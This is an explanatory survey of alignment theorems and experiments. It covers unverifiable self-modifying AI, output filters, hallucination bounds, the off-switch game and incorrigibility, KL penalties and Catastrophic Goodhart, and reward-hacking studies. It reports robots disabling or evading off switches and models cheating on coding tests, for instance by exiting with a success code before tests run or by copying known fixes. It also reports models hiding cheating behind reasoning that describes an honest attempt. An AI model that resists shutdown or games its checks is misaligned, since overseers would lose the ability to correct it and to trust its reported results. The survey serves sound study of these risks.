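*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that also rewrite their own code. It defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction, and it represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into its successor. The proof assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what a program computes, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions,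 no algorithm can tell for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, will survive the next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

A system can keep changing what it computes and still have a certificate of lasting safety, though Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it cannot. For example, a system could learn one new fact every day and pass all its answers through a filter that it cannot alter, which removes a forbidden word. What it computes keeps changing, but a short proof shows that no later version will ever output the word. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a procedure that works for all self-modifying programs.

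The paper also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help, because a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some behaviour, and an equally powerful one is just as hard to certify. This would matter if the supervisor had to predict everything the other system might ever do, but often it only has to decide whether to allow the next action, such as deleting a database. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular deployed system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question, and that a fixed finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may be intractable in the worst case.

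### Systems that stop and filter their outputs

Melo and colleagues propose building systems whose structure guarantees the required property, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Developers could build any number of verified systems by starting with a few components that have proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties.

The system must always stop, which developers can ensure with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. The system then runs the judge on every output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system gives a default answer that the judge is known to accept. Every released output therefore passes the judge, and nobody has to predict what the network will do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the developer chooses the program instead of having to check an arbitrary one.

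However, the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. A forbidden word is easy to detect, but detecting harm would probably require another trained network, which would also make mistakes. Melo and colleagues compare their proposal to existing classifiers that block dangerous outputs, and note that learned methods lack provable guarantees. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that an agent causes through a series of individually acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't solve it.

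They also suggest giving the system a utility function in which a cost for running time eventually exceeds any reward:

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time and the other letters are constants. If the reward is at most 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per step, the penalty exceeds every possible reward from step 47 on. This gives an agent that maximises U a reason to stop, but a trained network might not maximise U. A counter that cuts off the run works either way.

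Gumbau Mezquita objects to this approach using a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. Even if we can check each finite machine, no algorithm can determine for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures. The objection has some force against a system that could keep moving to larger computers. If the system's memory has a fixed limit, it could become only finitely many machines, and the theorem no longer applies.

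### Proofs that every model makes mistakes

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) is about a narrower failure, giving a wrong answer. In its formal setup, a "ground truth" function gives the one correct answer to every question, and a language model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove that for any list of language models that a computer could generate, some ground truth makes every model on the list hallucinate.

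The proof uses diagonalisation. Here is a version with three models and three questions whose answers are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal gives the correct answers, so A is wrong about the first question, B about the second and C about the third. The same construction works for an infinite list that includes every model at every stage of training. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

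Xu and colleagues infer that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, because their formal world is part of the real one. But their proof defines the correct answers based on the models' answers, whereas the capital of France doesn't depend on any model's output. The correct answers in the proof are also computable, so some program that isn't on the proof's list of models gets them all right.

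The theorem does matter for questions that are too hard for a given kind of model. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, so no model could write them all out, and a sensible model would say so. Xu and colleagues note that a model never hallucinates if it never answers questions outside its training data, and that the theorem doesn't apply to models that get information about the truth from other sources, such as databases. They also acknowledge that it doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities. Those errors presumably include many that annoy users.

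Even where the theorem applies, it allows the error rate to be tiny. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar proof and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That is a mistake, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven of them are among the first million whole numbers.

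Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version of the theorem, in which every computable model makes errors on the same ground truth. They then show that the probability of an error can still be made arbitrarily small. Suppose the probability that an input has n characters is 2⁻ⁿ, and a model is wrong about every input longer than 30 characters but right about the rest. It makes infinitely many errors, but a user encounters one only about once in a billion inputs.

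Their positive result requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. Because it assumes nothing about the structure of language, "enough" may be far more data than anyone could collect. But it shows that the existence of unavoidable errors cannot by itself explain why real models make as many errors as they do.

### Facts that appear only once

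Kalai and Vempala derive a rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), though under stricter conditions. They consider arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods and at most one such fact per document, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in real text.

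The argument uses a method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be new. Suppose a birdwatcher records four robins, three crows, an owl, a hawk and a wren. Three of the ten sightings are of species that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 30%. Similarly, if half of the facts in the training text appear only once, about half of the facts in future text will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to statements that aren't in the training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so about half of the factual statements it generates will be false.

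With at least 99% probability, and if no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, the simplest version of the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ S − C − 300F/H − 7/√n

where S is the share of facts that appear once, C measures miscalibration, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, S = 0.5, perfect calibration and a practically unlimited supply of falsehoods, the rate is at least 49.3%. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one, 300F/H is 0.82 and the bound guarantees nothing.

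Kalai and Vempala say that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The result gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes useless once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and derives further bounds. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined the relationship in experiments, but drew only qualitative conclusions because the size of the effects varied so much between models and datasets.

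### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a billion training examples appear only once, a calibrated model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because a model that was too confident or too cautious overall could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

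This applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it wouldn't be calibrated. Some errors also disappear with a better model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten attempts, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

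Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were scored this way. Under this scoring, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

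"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining earns zero. A model that is 80% confident expects to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should decline. At 95% confidence it expects 0.5 and should answer. Developers choose the scoring rule, and nothing in the theorems prevents them from choosing this one.

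The theorems don't determine how often a finished chatbot guesses. One way to measure this is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and find the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

A model that guesses on a higher share of the questions it can't answer correctly does not necessarily make more mistakes overall. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and answers wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong 5.9% of the time. One that answers 40% correctly and answers wrongly on 11% of the rest is wrong 6.6% of the time. The diagonal argument applies equally to every model, so it can't explain why one guesses more often than another. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, and developers can change how they train models. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces hallucinations.

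## Theorems about deference to humans and about penalised reward

Even if nobody can verify a trained model completely, developers can still keep an off switch and limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. One theorem gives conditions under which an AI system has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Another gives conditions under which the limit on training fails to protect against errors in the reward.

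### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) model a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the action's value will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot waits.

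Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about the action's value without any penalty for waiting, and such information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

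Waiting for the human helps the robot only if the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### Mistaken humans and confident robots

People also make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

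0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

The robot still waits if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. But the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot prefers to wait if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | e is below 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | e is below 9.5% |
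| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 prefers to act if there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop it. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error.

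Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, so that it defers more. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also pointed out that in their model the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

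The human in the game also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

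| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. So an assistant with exactly the human's goals may bypass a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often.

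### A robot with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a robot is uncertain but every possibility it considers is wrong. In one example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

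The faulty robot is still unsure what the human wants, but it prefers the risky action in both cases it considers, so it takes that action whatever the human says. This reduces the human's payoff by 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to do more good by carrying on. If the programmers instead make the robot shut down whenever it is told to, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route where nobody can tell it to shut down, the faulty robot will take it.

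The earlier theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot has correct beliefs about the human's preferences, given the evidence. Carey argues that safety should depend on something easier to get right, such as one small piece of code that developers can verify. The objection is strong because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they didn't foresee.

### What ordinary training leaves out

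To apply the off-switch theorem to a neural network, we have to assume that the network is uncertain about what people want, treats their decisions as evidence, and chooses actions accordingly. Ordinary training doesn't ensure any of this. Reinforcement learning gives each answer a single score and doesn't reward the network for representing other scores the answer might have received. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an agent in a Markov decision process can't learn more about its reward function, it can replace the possible reward functions with their average and behave the same. Reward is also a signal for updating the network, so the network may not be trying to maximise it at all.

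A network may still learn to defer, because its training text describes people asking for permission and developers can reward it for doing the same. But this deference has a different cause from the one in the theorem. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with every shutdown after researchers told it that shutdown took priority, and may just have been following the instruction.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying how much the human knows and how confident the model is. The robot in the game would defer less to a toddler than to an expert, and less when it was confident than when it was unsure. A model that had only learned to obey would defer equally in all these cases. Developers might well prefer such a model, since it would still stop when told to, even if it was confident and wrong.

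Training methods can also build in uncertainty about goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach of this kind. AssistanceZero trained an assistant in a version of Minecraft, where it had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the human had. This is evidence that such training is feasible in a game, but standard chatbot training does not work this way.

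### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Reward models are trained on a limited number of human judgements, so they sometimes give high scores to bad answers, especially strange ones. Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Bista gives the quantity that training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

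Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero if the two models are identical and large if π often gives answers that π₀ would almost never give. The training program can apply the penalty token by token. If π gives a token a probability of 80% and π₀ gives it 20%, the penalty for that token is β × ln 4, or about 1.39β.

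The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, if one answer scores two points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the KL penalty prevents this. They model the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error in its score. Whether the penalty works depends on the tail of X, which describes how quickly extreme errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as is typical of financial returns.

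If the rewards of the original model's answers have a heavy tail, there is provably a policy whose average reward is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the original model is as close to zero as you like. This policy rarely differs from the original model, but when it does, it gives an answer with an enormous reward.

In a heavy-tailed reward model, the share of the original model's answers that score above t might be 1/t³. In a light-tailed one, it might be e^(−t). In either case, raising the probability of such answers to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average reward.

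| t | Answers above t after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for the same gain in reward falls almost to zero as t grows. With the light tail, it settles at about 10, because answers above t are so rare that making them more common incurs a large penalty.

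If utility has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original model must have almost the same average utility. Such a policy can therefore gain a great deal of reward but almost no utility. "Catastrophic" here means that training failed to raise utility meaningfully, not that it caused a disaster.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, then weakening the penalty raises average utility without limit. They found a similar contrast between light- and heavy-tailed errors when they selected answers scoring above a high threshold, without a KL penalty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that heavy-tailed errors make optimising a measure more likely to harm the goal.

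Independence is a strong condition. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers without error but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Extremely high scores will then nearly always go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, even though the errors have a light tail and average zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study errors that depend on utility in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If utility and error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, the share of a high score that reflects real utility is about

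(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Suppose an answer's score is its utility plus an error. Let a be the variance of utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. In a linear fit, the share of a score increase that goes to utility is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, this share is 80%. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that utility keeps rising with the score as long as utility varies more than the error does. But if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the share is −25%, so answers with higher scores are worse on average.

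### How heavy the tails really are

Unlike the off-switch paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* tests its own bridge assumption. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, which more closely resembles a real starting policy.

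The scores for Llama's texts roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail, and so did the small model's scores for random tokens. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails.

However, 16,000 samples can't show much about the answers that matter most, because these can be extremely rare. In the heavy-tailed example above, an answer that scored over 1,000 originally had a probability of one in a billion. The researchers therefore also used an optimisation method designed for attacking chatbots to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence it found was so unlikely under the original chatbot that using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Other policies could gain far more reward at the same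 KL divergence.

This is good evidence that the worst case didn't occur in these reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The theorem is about errors, while the researchers measured rewards, so they had to infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed rewards. They think exceptions are unusual. The positive theorem also requires errors to be independent of utility, and the researchers expect that this doesn't hold. They also expect that future reward models may have heavier tails.

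Measuring tails is also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to compare the tails of toxicity scores for text from several models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to make its tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about a thirtieth as large. The tails also looked heavy when the scores ran from 0 to 1, but light once Zhou transformed the scores to remove those limits. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates were stable in this way. These mistakes made tails look heavier or more different than they were, so they are no reason to think Starling's tail is actually heavy.

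Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the policy in the theorem, because a program that learns from sampled answers can't reinforce an answer it never samples. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about the research, suggests a different safeguard: limiting how much more likely any single answer can become. If the limit were a factor of ten, an answer that began with a probability of one in a billion could never exceed one in 100 million.

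### Reward hacking with bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Developers now often use bounded rewards, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. These rewards have no heavy tail, but they don't prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent it either. Suppose the original model solves a task properly 8% of the time, cheats successfully 2% of the time and fails otherwise. Proper solutions and successful cheats both get a reward of 1, so the best policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.2, that factor is e⁵, or about 148. The model then solves the task 75% of the time, cheats 19% of the time and fails 6% of the time. The ratio is still four solutions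 to one cheat, but cheating is over nine times as common as before.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) confirms that a KL penalty can help or hurt. In some of its experiments without a penalty, cheating took over completely. In another, ordinary training had already made cheating rarer, and a strong KL penalty undid this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper therefore concludes that the penalty helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

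The penalty can help a lot when the judge is easy to fool. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on school maths problems. Either a fixed rule or another language model judged the answers, and the language model gave scores from 1 to 5. These are the accuracies of the larger model, which began at 37.5%:

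| Training method | Judged by a rule | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training against a language-model judge made the model's maths much worse, even though the reward was capped at 5. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add brackets and HTML tags that led the judge to score answers too highly. Their method, gradient regularisation, favours solutions whose reward doesn't depend on fine details of the parameters, and it worked better than the KL penalty. They note that some developers, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, have dropped the KL penalty when training on rule-based rewards.

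In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested larger models on programming tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on. A program could, for example, exit with a success code before the tests ran. The researchers told four open models about the possible cheats and asked the models not to use them. They trained each model with no KL penalty and with two different penalties, and every model learned to cheat in most of these settings. With a penalty, models were also more likely to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt. A penalty that keeps a model's text close to the original model's may therefore hide cheating without stopping it.

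These tasks were unusually hard and the prompts described the cheats, so the results don't show how often cheating occurs in ordinary training. When the researchers taught the models about the cheats through invented documents instead, two of the four didn't learn to cheat.

Reward hacking also occurs in models that nobody has set up to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 METR report of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. It also compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with extra reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which reviews this comparison, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning made reward hacking more frequent, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single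 rate.

In these cases, a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than the tail of the reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a tiny share of cheating examples in fine-tuning made some otherwise robust models cheat during later reinforcement learning. Models that could do the maths stopped doing it honestly because cheating was easier.

An agent can cheat and still receive a correct score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies programming tasks built from bugs that people have already fixed, where an agent may find the original fix in its environment and copy it. The copied code is correct, so its passing score is accurate. Measuring errors in the scores would not reveal the copying, because the reward depends only on the final code, not on how the agent produced it.
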